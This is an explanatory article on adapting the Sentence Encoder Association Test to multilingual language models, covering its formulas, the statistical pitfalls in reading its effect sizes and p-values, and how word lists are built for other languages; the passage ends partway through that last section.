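# The Sentence Encoder Association Test in multilingual language models: how to adapt it and how to read its effect sizes

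## What the test measures and where it came from

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) measures social bias in language models. A researcher gives the model short sentences about two groups of people, such as sentences with men's names and sentences with women's names, and about two sets of ideas, such as careers and family life. The model turns each sentence into numbers. The researcher uses these to calculate whether the first group is closer to the first set of ideas than the second group is, and reports the result as a single number, the effect size. May, Wang and colleagues introduced the test for English in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019). They adapted it from a 2017 test for single words, which copies the design of a 1998 psychology experiment.

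### Words and sentences as vectors

A language model represents a word or sentence as a vector, a list of numbers called an embedding. The model learns these numbers from how words are used in a large body of text. "Coffee" and "tea" appear near many of the same words (cup, hot, drink), so they get similar vectors. GloVe, the embedding method used in much of the early work on bias, derives its vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other. Its largest version has 300 numbers for each word.

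Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two vectors are. It depends on the angle between them and ignores their length. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If word vectors had only two numbers each, (1, 2) and (2, 4) would score 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) would score 0. A score of 0.4 between two real words means little on its own, so the tests in this family always compare scores with each other.

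Modern models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A model may keep a common name such as "Adam" whole and cut a rarer one such as "Latisha" into the subwords "Lat" and "isha". The rarer name then has two vectors, so the researcher needs a pooling rule to combine them.

GloVe's embeddings are static, meaning that each spelling has one vector regardless of the sentence. "Will" has the same vector in "Will is here", where it is a man's name, and in "Will it rain?", where it is a verb. Later models produce contextual embeddings, which depend on the surrounding text. BERT, which Google released in 2018, gives "Will" a different vector in each of those sentences. Contextual embeddings capture meaning better, but a name no longer has a single vector to look up, so a bias test has to put the name in a sentence first.

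BERT is a masked model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides, as in "The ___ barked at the postman". A generative model, such as those in the GPT series, learns to predict the next token from the text before it, so "The dog barked at the" might lead to "postman". This difference affects the vectors. In a generative model, the opening "Will" has the same vector in both example sentences because its vector can't depend on the words that follow. A multilingual model is a single network trained on text in many languages. XLM-R, a masked multilingual model, can produce vectors for both "She is a nurse" and the Turkish "O bir hemşire", whose pronoun doesn't indicate gender.

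### From response times to word vectors

The psychology experiment is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, designed it to pick up attitudes that people might not report when asked. A participant sorts words as fast as possible with two keys, in five steps:

1. Flower names go to the left key and insect names to the right.
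2. Pleasant words go left and unpleasant words right.
3. The two tasks alternate, so that flowers share a key with pleasant words.
4. Flowers and insects swap keys.
5. The tasks alternate again, and now insects share a key with pleasant words.

Someone who associates flowers with pleasantness should find the third step easier than the fifth. Half the participants did the two pairings in the opposite order. Among 32 students at the University of Washington, responses were about 167 milliseconds faster on average when flowers and pleasant words shared a key. The effect size was 1.35, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 or more large. In a second experiment, Korean American and Japanese American students responded faster when surnames from their own group shared a key with pleasant words.

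Researchers still disagree about what the IAT measures in a person. In the flower experiment, students' scores correlated only weakly with their questionnaire answers about flowers and insects. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, reanalysed data from thousands of online participants and found that a score the best-known IAT website labelled "moderate bias" was compatible with anything from almost no bias to a strong one. They add that better precision would not settle what the test measures. The tests for language models therefore take their design from a psychological test that is not an agreed measure of prejudice.

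Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) applied that design to word vectors in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) uses cosine similarity in place of response time, on the reasoning that people respond faster to words that are close in meaning. The word lists come from the psychological studies. The test for gender and careers uses eight men's names (such as John, Paul and Mike), eight women's names (such as Amy, Joan and Lisa), eight career words (such as executive, salary and office) and eight family words (such as home, parents and wedding). Using sets of words rather than pairs reduces the noise from words with several meanings.

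The test scores each name by how much closer it is, on average, to the career words than to the family words. It then subtracts the women's average score from the men's and divides the difference by how much the scores vary across all the names. A positive result means that the men's names lean further toward career than the women's names do, which can happen even when both groups are closer to the family words or both are closer to the career words.

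Caliskan and colleagues used GloVe vectors built from 840 billion tokens of web text and found an effect in the expected direction on every test they ran. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were (effect size 1.50), and European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41). Men's names were more strongly associated with career words, relative to family words, than women's names were (1.81). The corresponding IAT, taken online by some 39,000 people, had an effect size of 0.72.

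The two numbers are not on the same scale, because the variation comes from people in the IAT and from words in WEAT. They therefore do not show that the vectors are more than twice as biased as the people. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the work, also notes that the WEAT effect size cannot exceed 2. The IAT effect size has no such limit, and it reached 2.30 for one group of participants in the 1998 experiment.

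The results also depend on the choice of vectors. When Caliskan and colleagues repeated their tests with vectors built from Google News using word2vec, another static method, most effects persisted. But the effect for European American and African American names fell from 1.41 to 0.58, and the effect for young and old people's names fell from 1.21 to −0.08. They attributed the difficulty to a smaller body of text in which many of the names were rare.

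They also used "bias" broadly, to include harmless associations and accurate ones. In a companion analysis, the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those jobs in the United States. A large effect size may therefore reflect a prejudice, a fact about the labour market, or some mixture, and the effect size alone can't distinguish between them. The link to human attitudes is also less well tested than the parallel design suggests. Bhatia and Walasek (2023) noted that little research had examined how accurately biases in language predict implicit attitudes.

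### The 2019 extension to sentences

By 2019 researchers were moving from word vectors to sentence encoders, which produce a vector for a whole sentence. May and colleagues kept the WEAT calculation but replaced each word with a set of sentences. They made these by inserting the word into "semantically bleached" templates, such as "This is [word]" and "[word] is here", which should add almost no meaning of their own. "Adam" becomes eight sentences, including "That is Adam", "Adam is there" and "The person's name is Adam".

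The number of sentences for each word depends on its grammar. The noun "caress" appears in fourteen sentences, counting its singular and plural forms, while an adjective such as "soft" appears in three. In a list that mixes nouns and adjectives, the nouns therefore count more toward the average.

The study ran the test on seven English encoders. The simplest averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence. InferSent, GenSen and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) are models designed to produce sentence vectors. The three newest at the time, ELMo, the first GPT and BERT, produce contextual embeddings. Later work followed the pattern of this study, though all seven encoders are now outdated.

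Some of the tests were sentence versions of tests from 2017, including the comparison of flowers and insects. That comparison doesn't concern a social bias. It serves as a control, showing whether the method can detect an association that almost certainly exists. Two other tests were new.

One test concerned the "angry black woman" stereotype, which portrays Black women as loud, hostile and domineering. It compared fifteen given names common among white women with fifteen common among Black women. The attributes were eighteen adjectives from writing on the stereotype ("shrill", "argumentative", "sassy") and eighteen opposites. The first author chose the opposites ad hoc using an online thesaurus, and they include "servile" and "submissive" alongside "kind" and "calm". The stereotype combines race and gender, so separate tests of each could miss it.

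The other new test concerned a double bind that psychologists had described in the workplace. People see a woman who clearly succeeds in a male-typed job as less likable than a man in the same position, and they see her as less competent if her success is uncertain. May and colleagues tested for this using sentences that carry meaning of their own. For likability, they put the names into "[name] is an engineer with superior technical skills" and the adjectives into "The engineer is [word]". For competence, they shortened the first sentence to "[name] is an engineer". They also ran versions with bare words and with bleached templates to see whether an association depended on the engineering context.

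The effect sizes below are for the sentence versions. An asterisk marks results that stayed significant at the 0.01 level after correcting for the large number of tests, some of which would appear significant by chance.

| Test | Averaged GloVe | InferSent | GenSen | USE | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.56* | 1.65* | 1.22* | 1.38* | 0.42* | 0.81* | 0.62* |
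| European/African American names, pleasant/unpleasant | 0.52* | 1.07* | 0.97* | 0.32 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male/female names, career/family | 1.74* | 1.69* | 1.63* | 0.83* | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| "Angry black woman" | 0.62* | 0.98* | 1.05* | −0.19 | 0.52 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Competence side of the double bind (bleached) | 0.79* | 0.57 | 0.83* | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Competence side of the double bind (engineer) | 0.84 | 1.42 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
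| Likability side of the double bind (engineer) | 0.51 | 1.33 | 0.05 | 0.48 | −0.90 | −0.87 | 0.99 |

Older and newer encoders gave very different results. For men's and women's names with career and family, the effect size was 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors and 0.08 for BERT. The stereotype about Black women appeared clearly in three encoders but not in GPT or BERT. In the double-bind tests, the only results that remained significant after the correction came from the bleached sentences about competence. Those sentences don't mention engineering, so the results suggest a general link between women's names and incompetence but are not evidence of a penalty tied to the job.

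Changing only the wording could change the effect size a lot. On the competence test, BERT's effect sizes were −0.81 for bare words, 0.39 for bleached sentences and 1.17 for sentences about engineers, with the same names throughout. None of the three was statistically significant after the correction, so the differences may be partly noise. But a researcher who ran only one version could have reported a bias against men, hardly any bias, or a strong bias against women.

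### Why a low score is not a clean bill of health

May and colleagues warned against taking the table as evidence that newer encoders are less biased. In their view, SEAT can detect bias but cannot show its absence. The models were trained on ordinary human text, and nobody had taken explicit steps to control bias in them, so failing to find bias was weak evidence that it was absent.

The control test supports their caution. When they used bare words, the flowers and insects test gave an effect size of 1.50 for averaged GloVe vectors but only 0.22 for BERT, 0.20 for GPT and −0.03 for ELMo, none of the last three significant. BERT probably did encode the pleasantness of flowers, and the test missed much of it. Using sentences raised BERT's effect size to 0.62, so the test can detect some associations in BERT, and the 0.08 for careers is some evidence that BERT associates careers with gender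 only weakly. But 0.62 is still less than half of GloVe's 1.50 on an uncontroversial association, so the test is a poor basis for ranking the two encoders on gender bias.

The positive findings were also inconsistent between similar tests. Two of the 2017 tests are nearly the same. One compares mathematics with the arts on association with male and female terms, and the other compares science with the arts. They share seven of their eight arts words and five of the eight terms for each gender, so their results should agree. They did for sentences encoded by averaging GloVe vectors, with p-values of 0.00001 on both. The p-value here is the share of random regroupings of the target sentences that would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. For BERT the p-values were 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science, while for GPT they were 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science.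 Anyone who ran only one of the tests would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about at least one of these models.

May and colleagues also found that, in ELMo, race tests with longer word lists gave weaker evidence than those with shorter ones, the reverse of what would be expected statistically. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) later found a coding error that had distorted the ELMo figures, so this result is now weak evidence. The disagreement between the mathematics and science tests in BERT and GPT does not depend on ELMo, and it is enough to cast doubt on SEAT's assumption that a list of words or sentences stands for one coherent concept in the model, such as "science" or "pleasant". If swapping a few words changes the result, an effect found with eight men's names may not hold for another eight.

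May and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The templates might not be as neutral as they look, since "This is" and "There is" occur with different frequencies and combine differently with the words that follow. Or cosine similarity might be a poor measure of likeness for these encoders, which would also explain the erratic results for words tested without a template. In that case, they cautioned, the measured bias might not carry over to how a model behaves in use.

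Later researchers have followed up both ideas. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the sentences but compared the vectors of the names or words themselves, arguing that a vector for the whole sentence can obscure bias. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, examined the cosine by running the ten word-level tests from 2017 on seven models, before and after correcting for the way a model's vectors crowd into a few directions. More than 30% of the results gained or lost significance, and some effect sizes rose while others fell.

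## Computing the effect size and its p-value

The calculation uses three short formulas. The first scores a single target item w, which can be a name or a sentence containing a name, against the attribute sets A and B:

s(w) = mean cosine of w with the items in A − mean cosine of w with the items in B

Here is a made-up example with two men's names as X, two women's names as Y, career words as A and family words as B:

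| Target | Set | Mean cosine with career words | Mean cosine with family words | s(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | X | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Paul | X | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Amy | Y | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Lisa | Y | 0.24 | 0.27 | −0.03 |

The test statistic compares the two groups by adding up their scores:

S = sum of s(w) over X − sum of s(w) over Y

In the example S is 0.10 − (−0.02) = 0.12. The effect size uses means in place of sums and divides by the standard deviation of the scores:

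d = (mean of s(w) over X − mean of s(w) over Y) / standard deviation of s(w) over X and Y

The means are 0.05 and −0.01, so the numerator is 0.06. The denominator is the standard deviation of all four scores, which average 0.02 and have squared distances from that average that add up to 0.0046. Dividing this sum by 4 before taking the square root gives the population standard deviation, 0.034, and d = 1.77. Dividing by 3 instead gives the sample standard deviation, 0.039, and d = 1.53. With sixteen targets, the two versions of d differ by only about 3%.

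Confusing S with the difference in means causes a larger error. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a paper on synthetic training text for Indian languages, gives the effect size as s(X, Y, A, B) divided by the standard deviation, but that symbol usually stands for the sum S. A program that followed the formula literally would return 3.54 for the example. For lists of eight words, it would return eight times the correct d.

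The p-value comes from a permutation test. The test keeps the scores, deals them out again into two groups of equal size, and recalculates S. If group membership makes no difference, the real grouping should look like any other. Four names allow six groupings:

| Names placed in X | S |
|---|---|
| John, Paul (the real grouping) | 0.12 |
| John, Amy | 0.06 |
| Paul, Amy | 0.02 |
| John, Lisa | −0.02 |
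| Paul, Lisa | −0.06 |
| Amy, Lisa | −0.12 |

Only the real grouping reaches 0.12, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17, if ties count. Counting only strictly larger values gives a p of 0, which is absurd for a test on four names, but most papers print the formula with the strict inequality (>).

The standard test is also one-sided, so it can only detect an effect in the direction the researcher predicted. BERT's −0.81 on the word version of the competence test was in the opposite direction, so it could not have reached significance. A two-sided test counts large values of S in either direction. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used a two-sided test with 2,000 random regroupings to compare two kinds of job posting on their association with male and female terms.

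### What the public code does

May and colleagues released their code and describe its conventions in an appendix. The code uses the sample standard deviation and counts ties. It tries every regrouping when there are 100,000 or fewer, as is the case for lists of up to nine items per group. For longer lists it draws 99,999 regroupings at random and adds one to the count, so p cannot fall below 0.00001. The p-values of 0.00001 in their results are this minimum, so the true values could be smaller.

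The 2017 code for word vectors instead drew 100,000 regroupings, fitted a normal curve to the results and read the p-value off the curve. May and colleagues dropped this method because their data did not always follow a normal curve. With short lists, a fitted curve can also give a p-value below the minimum possible from counting actual regroupings.

WEFE, a Python library for bias tests on word embeddings, uses yet another set of conventions. The table shows each version's results for the four names.

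| Implementation | Standard deviation | Source of the p-value | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2017 code | Sample | Normal curve fitted to random regroupings | 1.53 | 0.06 |
| May and colleagues | Sample | Share of regroupings at least as large | 1.53 | 0.17 |
| WEFE | Population | Share of random draws that are strictly larger, after adding one | 1.77 | Usually 0.04 to 0.12 |

WEFE's p-value varies from run to run because the library draws names with replacement, so one "regrouping" may contain John three times and Lisa not at all. With sixteen words, drawing with replacement narrows the chance distribution by only about 3%. A worse flaw is that the two-sided option compares the absolute value of each random result with the signed value of the observed result, so every negative effect gets a p-value of 1. The output field named "result" holds S by default, and d is in a separate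 field.

Fair Embedding Engine's *Source code for fee.metrics.weat* also uses the population standard deviation. If a paper publishes the individual scores s(w), anyone can undo any of these choices by recalculating d and p in a few lines of code.

### What d ignores

If every score in the example were divided by 100, so that John got 0.0006 and Lisa −0.0003, the difference in means and the standard deviation would both shrink by a factor of 100, and d would still be 1.77. An effect size near the maximum can therefore come from differences in cosine too small to matter in any application. This is a particular concern with contextual models, whose cosines are often all high and close together.

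Adding 0.10 to every original score makes all four names lean toward career, and subtracting 0.10 makes them all lean toward family. In both cases d remains 1.77, because the constant cancels in the difference between group means and does not affect the spread. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) calls a lean shared by all the targets "skew" and proves that d does not detect it. This can hide a social bias. If the targets are occupations and the attributes are male and female terms, a model does not get a higher d for placing every occupation closer to the male terms. Reporting each group's mean score next to d would reveal the lean.

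The same group later published a shorter set of proofs. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, show that d always lies between −2 and 2 when the groups are equal in size and the population standard deviation is used. The proof has three steps:

1. Standardise each score by subtracting the overall mean and dividing by the standard deviation. In the example John becomes 1.18 and Paul 0.59.
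2. With m targets in each group, d equals 2/m times the sum of the standardised scores in X. Here that is 1.18 + 0.59 = 1.77.
3. If there are n standardised scores in all, any m of them add up to at most √(m(n − m)). With two equal groups, n is 2m and this limit is m, so d cannot exceed 2/m × m = 2.

Schröder and colleagues treat the third step as an optimisation problem and find that the sum reaches its limit only when all the scores in X are identical and all the scores in Y are identical. Using the sample standard deviation lowers the maximum d to 1.73 for four targets and 1.94 for sixteen. Unequal groups raise the maximum, and by the same lemma d can reach 2.31 for groups of 8 and 24, so a value above 2 is not necessarily a mistake.

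A high d therefore requires little variation within each group, and a more extreme stereotype can lower it. If John's score in the example rises from 0.06 to 0.30, the difference between the group means triples to 0.18, but d falls from 1.77 to 1.39 because the two men's names now differ more from each other.

Schröder and colleagues found this pattern in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. They scored stereotypically male and female job titles against 25 terms for each gender. A shorter selection of titles separated the two groups more clearly than a longer one, yet gave a lower effect size. The 2021 preprint reports a more extreme case in BERT, where replacing one of four occupations, "sociologist", with the more stereotyped "nurse" moved d from 1.73 to −0.09. This is hard to accept, because the swap widens the gap between the group means and so cannot change the sign of d.

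The effect size d can also be 0 when every item leans one way or the other. For example, if the scores are 0.06 and −0.06 in both X and Y, the group means are equal and d is 0. Schröder and colleagues prove that such cases exist for real vectors. They show that two targets get the same score whenever the difference between them is perpendicular to the difference between the attribute vectors. If all the scores are identical, d is undefined because the standard deviation is 0. This includes the case where every score is 0, which most people would call perfectly fair.

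The individual scores avoid both problems, since s(w) is 0 exactly when w is equally close to A and B. Unlike d, however, s(w) has a maximum that depends on how far apart the model places the two attribute sets, so a score of 0.05 may be large in one model and small in another. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the test can confirm a bias but is a poor measure of its size.

### Does the test overestimate bias?

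Some of these flaws hide bias. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) argue that WEAT instead systematically overestimates it, and they give two proofs.

The first concerns word frequency. In GloVe and word2vec, the dot product of two word vectors reflects how often the words occur together. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a target word unbiased if it has the same co-occurrence statistic with both attribute words, such as "man" and "woman", which makes its dot products with their vectors equal. Cosine similarity divides each dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, and a vector's length depends on how frequent the word is. If both dot products are 2, the target vector has length 1, and the attribute vectors have lengths 4 and 5, then the cosines are 0.5 and 0.4, and the unbiased word gets a score of 0.1.

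This shift is larger for targets that are more related to the attribute pair in general, so it doesn't cancel out of d as an equal shift would, and it can produce an effect between two groups of unbiased words. Because d ignores scale, even a slight difference in frequency could be enough in the idealised case in the proof. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that the problem often goes unnoticed with gender, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent. They see more risk with sets such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The proof covers GloVe and one version of word2vec, but not contextual sentence encoders.

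The second proof uses target sets of one word each. The standard deviation of two scores is half the distance between them, so d is always 2 or −2 unless the scores are equal. In the experiments, "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when the attributes were "woman" and "man". Both results had an effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0. For "dog" and "cat", a test statistic of only 0.001 also gave the maximum effect size.

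The p-values of 0 are less alarming than they look, because two words allow only two groupings and counting ties would raise each of those p-values to 0.5. The proof shows that d gives no information about size when each set has one word, but it does not establish how d behaves when each set has eight. Together with the results of Schröder and colleagues, this evidence supports the claim that d can be too high or too low, and that we cannot tell which from its value alone, but not the stronger claim that d systematically overestimates.

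Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a replacement that uses the dot product of the vectors without dividing by their lengths. Schröder and colleagues defend cosine in a 2021 preprint because applications such as document clustering use it to compare texts.

### Why 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 are the wrong benchmarks

Psychologists use a different effect size, Cohen's d, also written d, and conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Researchers often apply these labels to the WEAT effect size. Ono and colleagues call it analogous to Cohen's d and list the three benchmarks. The manual for sweater, a bias-testing package on the R Project site, also says the standardised score can be interpreted in the same way.

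The formulas differ in the denominator. Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation within the groups, while the WEAT formula uses the standard deviation of all the scores together, which includes the gap between the groups. Let D be the difference in means and W the standard deviation within the groups. If the groups are equal in size, each group mean lies D/2 from the overall mean, so the total variance is W² + D²/4. The WEAT effect size is therefore D / √(W² + D²/4), and solving for D/W gives:

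Cohen's d = d / √(1 − d²/4)

This version uses population standard deviations throughout.

| WEAT or SEAT d | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.87 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 1.9 | 6.1 |

The test's effect size and Cohen's d agree closely for small effects but diverge quickly as the test's effect size nears its maximum. The effect size of 1.81 found for careers in GloVe vectors in 2017 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 5, which would be extraordinary in a study of people. Differences near the top of the scale are also easy to underestimate, because an increase from 1.8 to 1.9 is a much larger change in Cohen's d than an increase from 0.8 to 0.9.

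Even after the number is converted, the benchmarks are unsuitable for SEAT. In a psychological study the standard deviation usually describes how much people differ, but in SEAT it describes how much the chosen names or sentences differ, which the researcher controls. Choosing eight very typical men's names instead of a varied set would reduce the variation within the group and raise d without any change to the model. The benchmarks also aren't adjusted for how large d tends to be by chance, which for short word lists is large enough to make "medium" meaningless.

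### How large d gets by chance

The permutation test lets us calculate this exactly. Regrouping the scores doesn't change their values, so the standard deviation in the denominator stays the same and only the difference in means varies.

Call the number of targets N and the sample standard deviation s. When half of the targets go into X at random, the mean of X has a variance of s²/N around the overall mean. The mean of Y lies equally far away on the other side, so the difference between the two means is twice as large and its variance is 4s²/N. Dividing by s and taking the square root gives the spread of d under chance:

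standard deviation of d = 2 / √N

The six ways of regrouping the four names give effect sizes of ±1.53, ±0.77 and ±0.26, which have a standard deviation of 1. For two sets of eight words, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the average absolute value of d is about 0.4 even when there is no association.

| Targets per group | Spread of d by chance | Average size of d by chance | d needed for a one-sided p of 0.05 |
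|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| 15 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The last two columns assume that the chance distribution is roughly normal. With eight words per group, noise alone produces an effect of about 0.5, and a "large" effect of 0.8 narrowly misses significance. The worked example in WEFE's documentation, with eight words in each set, reports d = 0.45 and p = 0.19, which matches the p-value the formula predicts. If a researcher drops the signs when averaging effect sizes over several tests, the noise doesn't cancel out, so the average stays well above zero even for a model with no bias.

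The permutation test treats the attribute words as fixed, so a significant result doesn't show whether the effect would hold for a different list of career words. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, argue more broadly that averaging the cosines before testing them creates false confidence. They simulated two groups of eight targets and two sets of eight attributes, drawing every cosine from the same distribution so that no association existed. One sample, which they picked because it was unusual, had an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. The difference was much less impressive in the individual cosines, where the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the groups ran from 0.005 to 0.061 for one attribute set and the gap for the other set was not significant.

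The effect in this example arose by chance, but such effects are rare. By the formula above, about 1% of such samples should show an effect of 1.27 or more in either direction. The permutation test works correctly when the targets are independent. Their point about averaging applies more strongly to the size of d. Averaging over more attribute words removes noise from each score, which shrinks the standard deviation. Under the conditions of their simulation, a gap of 0.02 between the group means would give a d of about 0.5 with eight words in each attribute set and about 0.8 with twenty-five. Effect sizes from lists of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

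Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose a Bayesian model of the individual cosine distances. It estimates how far each target word is from its own stereotypes, from other groups' stereotypes and from neutral control words, with an interval for each word and for the whole list. They applied it to lists for religion, gender and race in three sets of static vectors. The intervals were wide, the differences were mostly small, and lists of the usual length rarely gave strong evidence of systematic bias.

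### Sentences made from the same word

SEAT's templates appear to solve the problem of short lists by turning a few names into many sentences. Sixteen names in five templates make 80 sentences. Using 80 instead of 16 in the formula reduces the spread from 0.5 to 0.22, and the p-value for an effect of 0.5 drops from 0.16 to about 0.01.

Putting each name in several sentences adds much less independent data than the number of sentences suggests. "This is Adam" and "Adam is here" are both largely about Adam, so if the model associates Adam with careers, both sentences will reflect it. They are closer to two measurements of one name than to measurements of two names. A permutation test that shuffles sentences separately can put "This is Adam" in one group and "Adam is here" in the other. Splitting a name's sentences this way makes chance differences between the groups smaller than they would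 be if the sentences stayed together, so the p-values are too small.

How far 0.22 falls below the true spread depends on how similar the scores are for sentences with the same name. If all five sentences for a name had identical scores, the true spread would still be 0.5. If half of the variation were between names and half were random variation between sentences with the same name, it would be about 0.39. The figure of 0.22 would be correct only if the name made no difference to the score.

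In 2019, May and colleagues used permutation tests that shuffled individual sentences, with eight sentences for each name. On the competence test, averaged GloVe vectors gave an effect size of 1.62 for bare words and 0.79 for bleached sentences, but only the sentence result stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. On the race test, the Universal Sentence Encoder gave 0.52 for words, which was not significant at the 0.01 level, and 0.32 for sentences, which was significant before correction. These tests therefore overstate the significance of the sentence-level results, including the link between women's names and incompetence.

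The remedy is to average s(w) over all the sentences for a name, so that each name contributes one score, and then shuffle the names. Extra templates still reduce the noise in each name's score, but they cannot replace extra names. Averaging within each attribute word is also worthwhile, because it stops a noun with fourteen sentences from outweighing an adjective with three.

### Many tests, intervals and training runs

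A study that runs one test on five models in ten languages has 50 p-values. Even if no association existed, two or three of them would fall below 0.05 on average. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false positives by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. May and colleagues used the less strict Holm–Bonferroni version with a significance level of 0.01. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.01 divided by the number of tests, then the next with 0.01 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

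Researchers have to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. May and colleagues corrected across every test and model in their study. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied Bonferroni to its group comparisons only within each experiment, on the grounds that each experiment addressed a separate question. Either choice is defensible if researchers make it before seeing the results, but correcting only within each experiment leaves a higher chance of at least one false positive in the paper.

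Short lists also limit how small a p-value can be. Two sets of four words allow 70 groupings, so p cannot be lower than 0.014 when ties count, and no result can reach the 0.01 level. Two sets of eight allow 12,870 groupings and a minimum p of about 0.00008, which is too large to pass a Bonferroni correction at the 0.01 level with more than 128 tests. This probably helps explain why GenSen's word-level effect of 1.84 for careers lost its significance after correction, even though it was close to the ceiling of 1.94.

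A confidence interval would be more informative than a p-value, and the usual way to compute one is the bootstrap. The researcher draws words from X and from Y with replacement, recalculates d, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This fails badly with very short lists. In the four-name example, every possible resample gives a d between 1.74 and 2, which looks like a precise estimate of a huge effect, yet the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.17. Resamples repeat some words and omit others, so they understate the variation within the groups, and because d cannot exceed 2, the range is narrower still. The bootstrap is more useful with longer lists, as long as the researcher resamples whole words with all their sentences. Resampling the attribute words as well would include the uncertainty from the choice of those words, which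 the permutation test leaves out.

These calculations don't cover variation between training runs. In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) trained BERT five times in each of two sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data. On several tests, some runs gave positive effect sizes and others negative ones, and results were significant in some runs but not in others. Yet the models performed almost equally well on ordinary language tasks: on one sentiment test, the five smaller models averaged 91.2% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Aribandi and colleagues recommend limiting any conclusion to the specific trained model tested. A small p-value for one copy of BERT is evidence about that copy, and another copy trained the same way could give the opposite result.

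## Writing the word lists and sentences in another language

A researcher who adapts SEAT to another language must choose which tests to keep, which words and names to use, and how to word the sentences. Each choice can change the effect size even when the model stays the same.

### Which tests make sense

Four of the ten tests from 2017 depend on American names. Three compare European American with African American names, and one compares older people's names with younger people's. Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, dropped all four when they built WEATHub, a set of word lists in 24 languages. They thought the racial contrast had little relevance outside Western countries and the age category was too vague to carry over. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, had earlier dropped the same four from their experiments in six languages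 because most of the American names were missing from the vocabularies of their embeddings.

The remaining tests compare:

- flowers with insects, and musical instruments with weapons, on pleasantness
- men's names with women's names, on career and family
- mathematics with the arts, and science with the arts, on male and female terms
- mental with physical illness, on whether the condition is temporary or permanent

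Gender and illness are the only social divisions left, and there may be no English test to translate for the divisions that matter most in another society. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2025) reviewed 106 papers and found that researchers had added caste in India, household registration in China, and marital status in South Korea. It also found that Swedish and Korean researchers had merged race with ethnicity and nationality. *BhashaKritika* used manually written lists of 18 to 20 terms in Indian languages to cover caste, religion and regional identity as well as gender and race. Such tests have no direct English counterpart, but they cover biases that local people would recognise.

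Even the control test, which compares flowers with insects, needs checking. In a model trained only on Thai, Mukherjee and colleagues found that insects were significantly closer to pleasant words than flowers were, while a multilingual model gave the usual result. They decided to trust the Thai model after finding web pages that described insects as a delicacy in Thailand. However, their Thai annotator said that eating insects was common but didn't connect this to liking or disliking them. The delicacy explanation is weak evidence because it was found after the result, and the reversal could also mean that the test does not work in that model. Asking native speakers to rate the control words before running the test would help distinguish between these two possibilities.

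Bias tests cover the world's languages unevenly. Gamboa and colleagues counted 376 single-language tests in 67 languages, and 64% of them were in Indo-European languages. Hausa and Javanese, both among the 35 most widely spoken languages, had none. About 87% of the papers dealt with gender. Of 124 bias benchmarks, only 45 came with an explicit account of the cultural choices behind them. Another 65 involved local annotators or experts but left no record of the problems they dealt with, and 14 showed no attention to culture. For most published tests, readers therefore can't check how the researchers made the choices described below.

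### Three ways to make word lists

Lauscher and Glavaš created XWEAT by machine-translating the English lists into German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish, then having native speakers correct the translations. Where a translation had masculine and feminine forms, they asked for both, so "friend", one of the pleasant words, became "Freund" and "Freundin" in German. This keeps a masculine default from biasing the test, but it also counts "friend" twice. Averaging the two forms before averaging the list gives "friend" the same weight as the other words.

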